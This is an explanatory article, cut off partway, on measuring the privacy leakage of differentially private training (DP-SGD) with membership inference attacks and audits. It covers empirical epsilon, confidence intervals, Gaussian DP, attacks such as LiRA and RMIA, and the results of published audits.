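# Measuring how much differentially private models leak, with membership inference attacks on single and multiple records

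## What a privacy budget promises and how an attack measures it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on algorithms that work with personal data. An algorithm that satisfies it uses enough randomness that its output would look much the same with or without any one record in the data. Over the past decade, researchers have applied DP to machine learning, where a training algorithm fits a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to a large collection of examples. A model trained under DP comes with a stated privacy budget, written ε (epsilon). The smaller the budget, the less anyone can learn from the model about a single training record.

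Models trained without such protection can reveal which records were in their training data. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was among them. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail transaction records. They could only send inputs and read outputs. Their median accuracy was 94% against the Google models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trains a dosing model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

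The stated privacy budget limits how well any possible membership inference attack can do. Researchers can run a particular attack and measure its success rate. Much of the subject consists of the difficult task of comparing that rate with the limit and working out what the difference means.

### The guarantee

Call two datasets neighbours if one of them contains exactly one record that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

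Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition applies to each pair in both orders, so it limits how far a record's presence can raise or lower the probability of an outcome. The probability can change by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Informally, δ (delta) is the chance that this limit fails. It must be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record would satisfy the definition with a δ of about 1/n.

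The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and further computation on the output cannot weaken it. Its meaning depends on conventions. Some authors define neighbouring datasets by swapping one record for another, which changes ε by a constant factor. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, state the definition for everything that one person contributed, whereas many experiments protect one record at a time; a person with k records then has a weaker guarantee, kε when δ is zero. An ε means little without its δ, since a single algorithm satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. The guarantee reported for the 2020 US Census was an ε of 19.61 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) notes that whoever reports a guarantee may be tempted to choose a δ that gives a smaller ε.

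Small privacy budgets reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, the best private models reach about 60% accuracy at ε near 1 and need ε near 8 to pass 80%. The best models trained without privacy exceed 99%. So people train at ε = 8, where the worst-case guarantee offers dubious protection, and hope that real attacks reveal only a fraction of what the guarantee allows. They may be right, but this needs to be measured.

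### How DP-SGD earns its budget

The standard private training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which took its familiar form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent works in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the model's error on them (its loss) changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so move the parameters a long way towards fitting that record.

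DP-SGD limits how much any one record can affect a training step, then adds noise to mask the remaining effect. The trainer first draws a random batch, including each record independently with the same small probability q. For each record in the batch, the trainer computes a separate gradient and clips it, scaling it down to length C if it exceeds that threshold. Many non-private trainers also clip, but they can do so after averaging, whereas DP-SGD has to clip first because one record could otherwise dominate the average. After clipping, adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. The trainer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of that sum, divides by the batch size, and takes the step.

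Each noisy step of training leaks a little, and a procedure called a privacy accountant calculates the total over the thousands of steps in a run. Just adding up the ε of each step is correct but useless, because for accurate neural networks it gives values far above 10,000. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an output with and without the record. In their example, with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accountant gave an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general theorem available before.

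Those two figures differ only because the proof improved; the training, its noise and the resulting model were the same. The stated budget is therefore an upper bound on the leakage, and it may be higher than the smallest ε that the algorithm satisfies. Modi and colleagues call that smallest value the true privacy parameter, and usually nobody can compute it.

### What has an epsilon, and what does not

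Both probabilities in the definition are taken over the training algorithm's random choices of which records enter each batch and what noise to add. A finished model is one outcome of those choices, so ε describes the algorithm, not the model. Two models trained by the same algorithm with ε = 4 may differ in how easily an attacker can pick out a given record.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) sorts membership experiments by what the experimenter holds fixed between repetitions, which determines what each experiment measures. The experimenter can fix a record and the rest of the dataset, choosing both to be as revealing as possible, and retrain repeatedly with fresh randomness. This closely matches the definition of DP. Fixing only the record and redrawing everything else gives the average leakage about that record. The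 experimenter can also fix one trained model and test many records against it, as a company might before releasing the model to customers. In the paper's most general game, the experimenter redraws the data, the model and the target record every time, and the result is an average over all of them.

"Effective leakage" has a definite meaning only for a specified attack and a specified object of attack. Here it means what attacks of a specified kind achieve against a trained model, as opposed to what the stated budget permits. An audit is a stricter experiment that runs membership inference under controlled conditions to bound the algorithm's ε from below.

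Low effective leakage is not always due to DP. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) reports an attack on a logistic regression model, a simple kind of classifier, trained without noise. The attack correctly identified 5,179 members of the training set, but only 56% of the records it flagged were members. The private versions of the model looked similarly safe, but crediting the privacy budget would have been a mistake, because the model was too simple to leak much to that attack even without noise.

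### From guesses to a lower bound

An audit is based on a game between a trainer and an attacker. The trainer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include a particular record z in the dataset D, then runs the training algorithm. The attacker sees the output and guesses "member" or "non-member". Over many rounds, we measure the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it labels "member", and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it labels "member".

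The definition of DP applies to these rates directly. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker would guess "member". The TPR is the probability that training with z gives an output in S, and the FPR is the probability that training without z does. Substituting these into the inequality gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same step for the outputs outside S gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. An auditor turns both around. If somebody has an attack with known error rates, ε must be at least as large as

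ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)),

and the auditor keeps the larger of the two. If the result exceeds the stated budget, something is wrong with the proof or with the code. If the result falls below the budget, the audit has found no violation, and that is all it has found; a better attack might have done better.

If an attacker flags 200 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, the TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1%. With δ = 10⁻⁵, which hardly affects the result here, the estimate of ε is ln 20, or about 3.0. But these rates come from samples, and another sample might easily have produced fifteen false alarms instead of ten. Auditors usually allow for this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain the true rates that are plausible given the observed count. At 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8% for the FPR and from 17.6% to 22.6% for the TPR.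 The auditor must use the low end for the TPR and the high end for the FPR, which gives ln(0.176 / 0.0183), or about 2.3. This is the empirical epsilon, the lower bound on ε that the measured error rates support at a given confidence level.

Correcting for a limited number of trials lowers the estimate of ε more when the events being counted are rarer. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with a stated budget of 4 and had a TPR of 1.7% at an FPR of 0.2%. The ratio of those rates alone gives an ε of about 2.1, but the correction for 1,000 trials lowers it to 0.31. They note that such a result could mean either that the budget is far too pessimistic or that the attack was weak, and that the two can't be distinguished from the number alone.

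The number of trials also limits the ε that an audit can report, however good the attack. If the attacker makes no errors in 1,000 trials with the record and 1,000 without, the true error rates could still, at the same confidence, be as high as 0.37%. The bound is then ln(0.9963 / 0.0037), or 5.6, so an audit that reports 5.6 against a budget of 10 may have tested an algorithm that leaks everything. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. It is 3.3 for 100 trials on each side and 7.9 for 10,000. To establish a lower bound of 8 on ε, an auditor would need about 11,000 trials on each side without an error, which means training 22,000 models if each trial requires its own. The CIFAR-10 experiment was one of a set of 1,000-trial runs on three small datasets that together took 3,000 hours of GPU time.

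Clopper–Pearson intervals assume that the trials are independent, as they are when each verdict comes from a separately trained model. If the 2,000 verdicts in the example all came from one model, they would share its noise, and the 2.3 would describe only how that model performed against that attack, without bounding the algorithm's ε. Getting a valid bound from a single run is possible but requires a different argument. The attacker must also fix in advance how strong a signal counts as "member". Auditors commonly try many thresholds on the same data and report the best result. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) do this in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, but acknowledge that the resulting bound is technically not valid.

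Papers also use the term in different ways. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for privacy auditing, offers one method that resamples the planted records and reports the highest upper end of the 95% confidence intervals. This is a sensible enough cautious summary of an attack's success, but it is not a lower bound on ε. It is therefore not comparable with a Clopper–Pearson figure, which uses the lower end of the interval.

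### Separation

The direct method wastes what the auditor knows about the noise. In one step of DP-SGD, the noisy sum, measured along the direction of a single record's gradient, follows a bell curve when that record is absent. Including the record in the batch shifts the curve's centre by up to C in that direction and leaves its width unchanged. The noise has standard deviation σC, so the two centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations of the noise apart. This distance is the separation, μ (mu).

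*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) defines an algorithm as μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. Two steps with separations μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined separation of √(μ₁² + μ₂²). At a given FPR, the lowest share of members that an attacker can miss is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ), where Φ(x), the standard normal cumulative distribution function, is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives this formula.

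An attacker who cares only about being right as often as possible, with members and non-members equally common, puts the threshold halfway between the two centres. Both error rates are then 1 − Φ(μ/2), so the attacker's balanced accuracy is Φ(μ/2). (A stated ε caps guessing accuracy too, more loosely, which becomes useful when somebody has to choose a budget.) A formula also links μ to the usual parameters: a μ-Gaussian private algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

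δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Working it through for a δ of 10⁻⁵ gives these values for the best possible attack on a mechanism that is exactly Gaussian:

| Separation μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 69% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 84% | 14% |

With Gaussian noise, an attacker facing an ε of 10 is still wrong one time in six, even though the corresponding worst-case factor of 22,000 sounds like no protection. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a conservative conversion, which is exact in the bottom row of the table and errs on the strict side in the others. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) supports reporting μ, finding that in many practical scenarios it carries practically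 the same information as the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* objects that μ can be a loose summary for mechanisms whose noise is not Gaussian.

Estimating μ first can greatly reduce the number of observations an audit needs. Nasr and colleagues calculate μ from the upper confidence limits on the two error rates, as Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR), and convert the result to ε. In a test on a worst-case dataset, with every training step visible, they came close to the theoretical ε with 1,000 observations, while the direct method needed 100 million.

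The gain comes entirely from an assumption about the tails of the distribution, which the auditor never observes. For the attacker with 200 hits and 10 false alarms, the direct method certified an ε of 2.3. From the same counts, the Gaussian method gives a separation of at least 1.16, and hence an ε of about 5.2. The larger figure is fair when the auditor sees the noisy gradients themselves and the record is in every batch, because the assumption then nearly follows from the code, but when the auditor sees only the finished model's loss on a record, the Gaussian shape is a guess. Modi and colleagues list this extrapolation and the testing of many thresholds at once among the heuristics that can inflate an empirical ε, and they construct counterexamples in which the formal guarantee fails. They still use both heuristics because the earlier audits that reported nearly tight results did.

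### What the attacker sees and controls

An empirical epsilon is measured under a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can observe and tamper with. The proof for DP-SGD assumes a strong attacker, who sees the model after every step and may have chosen all the other training data. The assumption about the data is deliberate, since DP is meant to hold for any dataset. The assumption that the attacker sees every step is a by-product of accounting for privacy step by step. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, for deep networks, there was no known way to exploit the fact that most trainers publish only the last model.

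They tested six attackers, listed here from the strongest to the weakest.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| The model after every step | The whole dataset, and a gradient inserted during training |
| The model after every step | A gradient inserted during training |
| The model after every step | One planted record, redesigned as training goes on |
| The model after every step | One planted record, fixed in advance |
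| The final model | One planted record, fixed in advance |
| Answers to queries | Nothing; the target is an ordinary record |

A canary is a record that the auditor adds to the training data or leaves out at random. It is often a mislabelled photograph or an image optimised to disturb the model, because such records leave a more visible trace than typical ones. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) introduced the use of poisoned records to audit DP-SGD. The auditor learns about worst-case leakage from a canary, but may learn little about leakage from an ordinary customer's record in the same dataset.

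Modi and colleagues rightly complain that papers use the common labels "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. They prefer to ask separately whether the attacker sees the intermediate models or only the final one, and whether the attacker designs an input or directly designs a gradient. Trainers can influence the answers. A trainer who computes all gradients in-house and publishes no checkpoints rules out the upper four rows of the table. In federated learning, many participants compute updates on their own data and send them in, so a malicious participant can submit any gradient, and the second row describes this case realistically.

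### How the attacks work

According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), nearly all membership inference attacks compute a score for a record and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on training records, so an attacker can guess "member" whenever the loss is below the threshold.

On a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, this attack is right about 60% of the time. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined where it succeeds. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which should be the likeliest members, the attack was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack was therefore good at identifying non-members, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Low loss mostly indicates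 that a picture is easy to classify, and a model does well on easy pictures whether or not it was trained on them.

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first reliably identifies anyone. Researchers therefore customarily report the TPR at a low FPR, usually 0.1% or less, alongside the average. A low FPR also matters for the empirical epsilon, because the FPR is in the denominator of its formula. An attack with 64% accuracy and equal error rates supports an ε of ln(0.64 / 0.36), less than 0.6, however many trials the auditor runs. A TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% would support an ε of 4.4 if the rates were exact.

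Those two sets of rates can describe the same attack. They are close to what Carlini and colleagues measured for their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, on CIFAR-10 models trained without privacy protection. LiRA relies mainly on shadow models, which Shokri and colleagues introduced. The attacker trains these models to imitate the target, using known data, and learns from them how outputs differ when a record is in or out of the training set. Shokri and colleagues used them to train classifiers that separate members from non-members, one for each label the target model can give. LiRA uses them to calibrate its test separately for each record.

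The attacker trains shadow models, 256 in most of the experiments, on random halves of the available data, so that each record is in the training set of half of them. For each record, the attacker collects the confidence that the shadow models assign to the correct label and rescales it from p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly normal. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. The attacker queries the target model once and computes how much more likely its rescaled confidence is under the first curve than under the second. An easy picture no longer triggers a false alarm, because both curves lie in the same place. In an offline version that takes less compute, the attacker trains only models without the target record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually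 high for a non-member. This lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by at most a fifth.

LiRA remains the usual benchmark. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still calls it the attack widely regarded as the best at extremely low FPRs when the attacker can only query the model. But its fitted curves are poor when there are few shadow models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) designed RMIA for that situation in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. RMIA compares the target record with many others from the same population. For each record, the attacker computes the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under an average reference model, their name for a shadow model. The target record's score is the share of the other records whose ratio it exceeds by a set margin. With only one or two reference models, RMIA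 had two to four times the TPR of earlier attacks at low FPRs. An attacker with little compute can therefore be much more dangerous than the earlier attacks implied, and a model may have looked safe against LiRA only because the attack used too few shadow models.

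## Auditing by training the model many times

In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues audited DP-SGD by training thousands of models, half of them with a canary in the data. Their lower bound on the privacy loss was well below the stated budget, and later audits were largely attempts to find out whether the gap came from a weak attack or a loose proof.

### One audit from start to finish

They took 6,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small clothing photographs, and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart. They first had to design the canary. People who poison image classifiers usually stamp a pattern, such as a white square, on a few training pictures and change the labels. This attack relies on very large gradients, which clipping shortens. When the network was trained with clipping but no noise, the white-square attack never gave a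 lower bound on ε above 0.11, even though training without noise has no privacy guarantee.

A short gradient can still stand out if other records' gradients rarely point the same way. Jagielski and colleagues therefore computed the direction in which the training pictures varied least and built an artificial picture along it, scaled to about the same length as a real one. They gave it the label that an already trained model rated least likely. They planted one, two, four or eight copies and kept the best result, dividing each bound by the number of copies, k, because DP guarantees only kε for k records.

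Next they trained 500 models with the canary and 500 without, only to choose the attacker's threshold. They then trained 500 more of each and counted the errors at that threshold. Using separate models for the two steps keeps the bound valid but requires 2,000 models per configuration. They converted the counts into a lower bound on ε with Clopper–Pearson intervals at 99% confidence. With 500 trials on each side, a perfect attack on a single canary would have given a lower bound of 4.54.

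At a stated budget of 4, the highest empirical epsilon was 0.89. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, it was 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary membership inference attack.

The 0.89 depended on starting every model from the same weights. With the usual random start, the figure fell to between 0.08 and 0.54, depending on the clipping threshold. The gap was larger in training without noise, where the attack was perfect from fixed weights and reached the ceiling of 4.54, but supported only 0.10 to 0.79 from random weights, even though an algorithm without noise has no finite ε in the usual analysis. Random starts make the finished models differ even without the canary, so the canary's effect is harder to detect. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, including ones the attacker knows, so an auditor may fix them.

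Better accounting had already lowered the stated budget of DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with simple addition. Even a loose empirical bound can limit how much further it could fall. These audits mostly found an empirical epsilon within a factor of about ten of the budget, which rules out another 1,000-fold reduction.

### Giving the attacker more power

In 2021 Nasr and colleagues investigated what an attacker would need to close the remaining gap by adding one capability at a time. Their weakest attacker, who could only query the finished model, gave the CIFAR-10 result mentioned earlier, 0.31 against a stated 4. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) report in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* that they could not replicate the results for this attacker. They then learned from the 2021 team that the published figures were for worst-case records, although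 the 2021 paper describes randomly chosen ones.

Seeing the model after every step helped the attacker surprisingly little while the planted record stayed the same. Redesigning the record during training helped more, raising the empirical epsilon from 0.25 to 0.37 on the shopping data at a stated budget of 2. The next attacker inserted gradients directly, choosing parameters that training hardly moved, pushing half of them up and half down, and later checking whether the two groups had moved apart. This attack gave an empirical epsilon of 0.3 at a stated budget of 1.

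The other records still made the canary harder to detect, because their gradients vary from batch to batch and add noise that the proof does not count as protection. The strongest attacker removed this noise by choosing the whole dataset. It consisted of random inputs, each labeled with the untrained network's own prediction, so the gradients were zero. The attacker also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to zero, because otherwise the privacy noise would have changed the weights and made the gradients nonzero again. The empirical epsilon rose to 3.6, compared with a stated epsilon of 4.

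Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the stated budget has to cover it because the proof allows any dataset and any learning rate. The algorithm's true ε at these settings therefore lies between 3.6 and 4, subject to the audit's confidence level. Better privacy accounting can't lower the budget much further without a new assumption about the data or the attacker. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the era of "free privacy", in which better proofs kept lowering the ε of an unchanged algorithm, was over.

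### Nearly tight results on ordinary data

It was still unclear whether only unrealistic datasets leak this much. On the real CIFAR-10 dataset, audits in which the attacker could insert gradients had given a lower bound on ε of less than 1, when the stated ε was 8. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues raised this bound to between 5.8 and 7.1.

Their canary was a gradient with zeros in every coordinate except one, which was set to C, the maximum length that clipping allows. A large network has so many parameters that the ordinary gradients in a batch should have almost no component in that direction. At every step the auditor drew two batches, added the canary to one, added noise to both, and measured how far each noisy gradient sum pointed along the canary. After rescaling, the scores without the canary were centred on 0 and those with it on 1. Each step supplied a new pair of observations, so the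 audit needed two training runs instead of thousands.

The auditor estimates the leakage of a single step from these scores, then uses a privacy accountant to calculate the leakage of the whole run. For a CIFAR-10 model with 79% accuracy and a stated budget of 8, this gave 5.80 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 7.09 with a Bayesian method explained below. Converting the error rates directly, which ignores the known shape of the noise, gave only 3.63 with Clopper–Pearson intervals, so most of the improvement came from using the noise distribution. The data hardly mattered, as images of random pixels with random labels gave 7.14 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 7.12 with the Bayesian method.

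The method has another drawback besides its assumption about the noise. The auditor measures individual steps and relies on the accountant to combine them, so they would probably miss a mistake in how the code draws its batches. For this reason, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, treat "end-to-end" as a separate goal from efficiency and tightness. They argue that some efficient and tight audits require such aggressive changes to the training code that they may miss a large class of bugs. In their assessment, nobody has yet achieved all three goals together for DP-SGD.

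Nasr and colleagues also replaced the inserted gradient with a designed picture while still observing every training step. For stated budgets below 10, the results stayed nearly tight with a Wide ResNet but were much looser with a simpler convolutional network. The first 250 steps gave a higher bound than all 2,500 because the designed pictures became less effective late in training.

### When only the final model is visible

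Many trainers publish only the finished model. To audit that case, Nasr and colleagues added a blank or mislabelled picture to the training data, trained 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without, and looked only at each finished model's confidence on the picture. On CIFAR-10 they measured an empirical epsilon of about 1.6, compared with a stated epsilon of 8, and with random data they detected no leakage.

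When they kept the clipping but removed the noise, the same audit returned between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping threshold, out of a maximum of 44. (Values that high depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, because 2,000 models are too few to certify them directly.) Clipping alone evidently gives almost no protection. The planted picture was therefore not the reason for the low figure with noise, though that figure might still reflect a weak attack.

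Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) found a better attack in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They still planted only one record and used only the final model, but they changed the starting weights. Earlier auditors had fixed these weights at randomly drawn values. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the network without privacy on half of the data, then trained it privately on the other half. Because the network already handled ordinary pictures well when private training began, their gradients were small and the planted record's gradient stood out.

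At a stated budget of 10, the empirical epsilon on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.69 with random starting weights to 4.96 with chosen ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose from 3.41 to 6.48. Models trained on smaller datasets leaked more, and with only 1,000 training records the figures were 6.95 and 7.21. Training only the last layer of an already trained network, a common, low-compute way to adapt a model privately, gave 8.30 with chosen starting weights for that layer and 7.69 even with random ones.

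An attacker who chooses the starting weights is more realistic than one who sets the learning rate to zero. Many trainers download a public model and fine-tune it on private data, and whoever published that model chose the weights. The measurements have weaker support. The full-training results come from 100 models trained with the canary and 100 without, which can certify an ε of at most 3.3 by the direct method. The 4.96 and 6.48 therefore depend on assuming that the finished models' losses follow the pattern of Gaussian noise. The threshold was also chosen on the same models that were measured, which is a common shortcut. All the private training used the entire dataset at every step, so every step included the canary.

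In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024), the attacker again sees only the final model but may plant gradients. Hiding the intermediate models need not help against such an attacker. Suppose the attacker inserts the same gradient, of length C, at each of T steps, in a direction where every other record's gradient is zero. The T shifts add up to TC in the final model, while the independent noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only √T · σC. The separation, which is the shift divided by this standard deviation, is therefore √T/σ. An attacker who watched every step and combined T separations of 1/σ would also get √T/σ. Gradients from ordinary records don't add up this cleanly, because each record's gradient changes as the weights change and other records' gradients lie partly in the same directions.

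Modi and colleagues describe both of these 2024 audits as nearly tight, a term they illustrate with a result within 30% of the stated budget. That description is a little generous for the audit with planted pictures, whose full-dataset results were 35% and 50% below the budget.

The table sets the main results side by side, with the assumptions that separate them.

| Year | Training data | What the attacker sees | What the attacker plants or chooses | Stated ε | Empirical ε |
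|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fashion-MNIST | Final model | Poisoned records; fixed starting weights | 4 | 0.89 |
| 2021 | Artificial | Every step | Gradients, the dataset and the learning rate | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Every step | Gradients | 8 | 5.80 or 7.09 |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Final model | One picture | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | Final model | One picture; random starting weights | 10 | 0.69 |
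| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | Final model | One picture; chosen starting weights | 10 | 4.96 |
| 2024 | MNIST | Final model | One picture; chosen starting weights | 10 | 6.48 |

### What a tight audit proves

A tight audit leaves little room to prove a smaller ε for the same algorithm, because it shows that some attacker within the stated threat model can do almost as well as the proof allows. Anyone who wants a smaller ε must then change the algorithm or rule that attacker out. For convex models, a simpler class in which training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, theorists have shown that publishing only the final model gives a much stronger guarantee. The 2024 results limit what a similar theorem could promise for neural networks. Under the Gaussian assumption, a theorem that allowed arbitrary starting weights could not lower the MNIST ε from 10 to below about 6.5.

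This result is much less informative about weaker attackers. In 2023 the same team audited the same kind of network, with the same pictures and stated privacy budget. They measured an epsilon of about 7 for an attacker who inserts gradients and sees every training step, but 1.6 for one who inserts a picture into the training data and sees only the final model. A hospital that trains on its own computers and publishes just the finished model faces an attacker more like the second.

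But the hospital can't adopt 1.6 as its guarantee. The figure for final-model attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.69 to 4.96 when someone found better starting weights for the attack, with no change to the privacy noise or to the attacker's view of training. Drawing starting weights at random and keeping them secret blocks that particular attack and is worth doing, but no one has yet proved that it lowers ε. Modi and colleagues go further and design a filter to lower the measured figure itself, which a later section examines.

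### Watching a model through several updates

Companies often release a model, train it on new data, and release it again. An attacker who sees each version has more information than one who sees a single finished model, but less than one who sees every training step. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) studies such an attacker, who also knows which update would have added the target record to the data.

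Their simplest case is a running average. Suppose an organisation collects ten records a month and publishes the average of all records so far, and the target is added in the fifth month. In the tenth release, the target is one record among 100. But anyone with the fourth and fifth releases can multiply the fifth average by five, subtract four times the fourth, and recover the exact average of the fifth month's records, where the target is one among ten. If the target lies five standard deviations from the mean, the separation is about 1.6, compared with 0.5 for someone who sees only the tenth release. The other releases add no information about the target, which Michel and colleagues call the isolation property. As data accumulates, the latest release alone reveals less about the target, but the fourth and fifth together reveal just as much as before.

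For models trained with DP-SGD, their attacker compares the weights just before and after the relevant update, and checks whether the change points along the target record's gradient. The test gives less weight to directions in which ordinary gradients vary a lot. It assumes that batch gradients follow a Gaussian distribution. A poor fit would weaken the attack, but the bound on ε would still hold because it comes from measured error rates. They were also stricter than most auditors about thresholds. They fixed 99 thresholds using 100 separate rounds, then widened the confidence intervals to account for testing them all on the 1,900 rounds used to measure error rates.

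In audits of a simple classifier on Fashion-MNIST, at a stated privacy budget of 8, only this attack's bound stayed above zero as the number of releases grew. It also beat attacks that used only the loss on the target. Attackers did better when they knew the update than when they had to guess it, and later insertions were easier to detect.

The 2021 finding that intermediate models added little probably differs from this one because of how long the canary stayed in the training data. In 2021 it was there throughout training, so the final model still showed its effect, whereas here it was used in only one update and later training could hide its effect. The isolation argument fails if the record remains in the training data for later updates, or if the attacker missed the release just before the record was added. The DP-SGD result therefore doesn't cover a company that retrains on all its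 old data every time.

### Getting more from each model

Auditors of simple private algorithms once ran them millions of times. That is impractical for a neural network, and so are even 1,000 runs for a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Audits need so many runs partly because of the statistics. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, the auditor assumes the worst plausible value for both error rates, although both are less likely to be that bad at once than either is alone.

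Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues instead calculate a probability distribution for ε, called a posterior. They start with a standard prior that assumes little about either error rate. After N trials with k errors, the distribution for that rate is Beta(k + ½, N − k + ½), a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as N grows. Multiplying the curves for the two rates gives a probability for every pair of rates. For each ε, they add up the probability of all the pairs that an (ε, δ)-private algorithm could produce. These sums give the posterior, and cutting 5% from each end gives a 90% interval.

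In their worked example, an attacker misses 35 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. Separate intervals for the two error rates give a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, while the posterior gives 0.522 to 1.268. For an attack with 60% accuracy, an auditor would need about 1,500 trials to estimate ε to within 0.15 with Clopper–Pearson, and just over 500 with the posterior. In experiments on image and text classifiers, the posterior intervals were 34% to 40% narrower for the same 1,000 trials.

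Even with this saving, a weak attack gives a wide interval. For CIFAR-10 models with a stated budget of 10 and the most exposed records as targets, Clopper–Pearson intervals ran from zero to infinity. The posterior narrowed this to between 0.15 and 6.4, which is still not much help. The upper end applies only to this attack, and a stronger one might exceed it. Nasr and colleagues, who used the method to get their figure of 7.09, caution that a Bayesian interval means something different from a confidence interval, and that it is unclear whether the numerical approximation yields a statistically sound lower bound.

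Auditors can also train fewer models by testing many records on each one. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted one record from each of 10, 100 or 1,000 pairs in the same training set and had the attacker guess which record of each pair was there. They compared the resulting posteriors with those from one guess per model, which took 6,666 models and roughly 10,000 hours of GPU time. For private CIFAR-10 models and randomly chosen records, the results barely differed. With the most exposed records, 100 guesses per model still worked well, but 1,000 guesses from a single model gave a large error. For models trained without DP, the shortcut was less accurate and often underestimated leakage.

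Close agreement in these experiments doesn't prove that the shortcut gives a valid bound. An auditor who can train the model only once needs a proof that accounts for the guesses all sharing that model's noise.

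## Auditing with many planted records in one training run

Steinke and colleagues gave such a proof in 2023. Their auditor takes thousands of canaries, decides separately whether to include each one in the training data, and trains a single model. The audit takes little more computation than training that model.

### One model and many coin tosses

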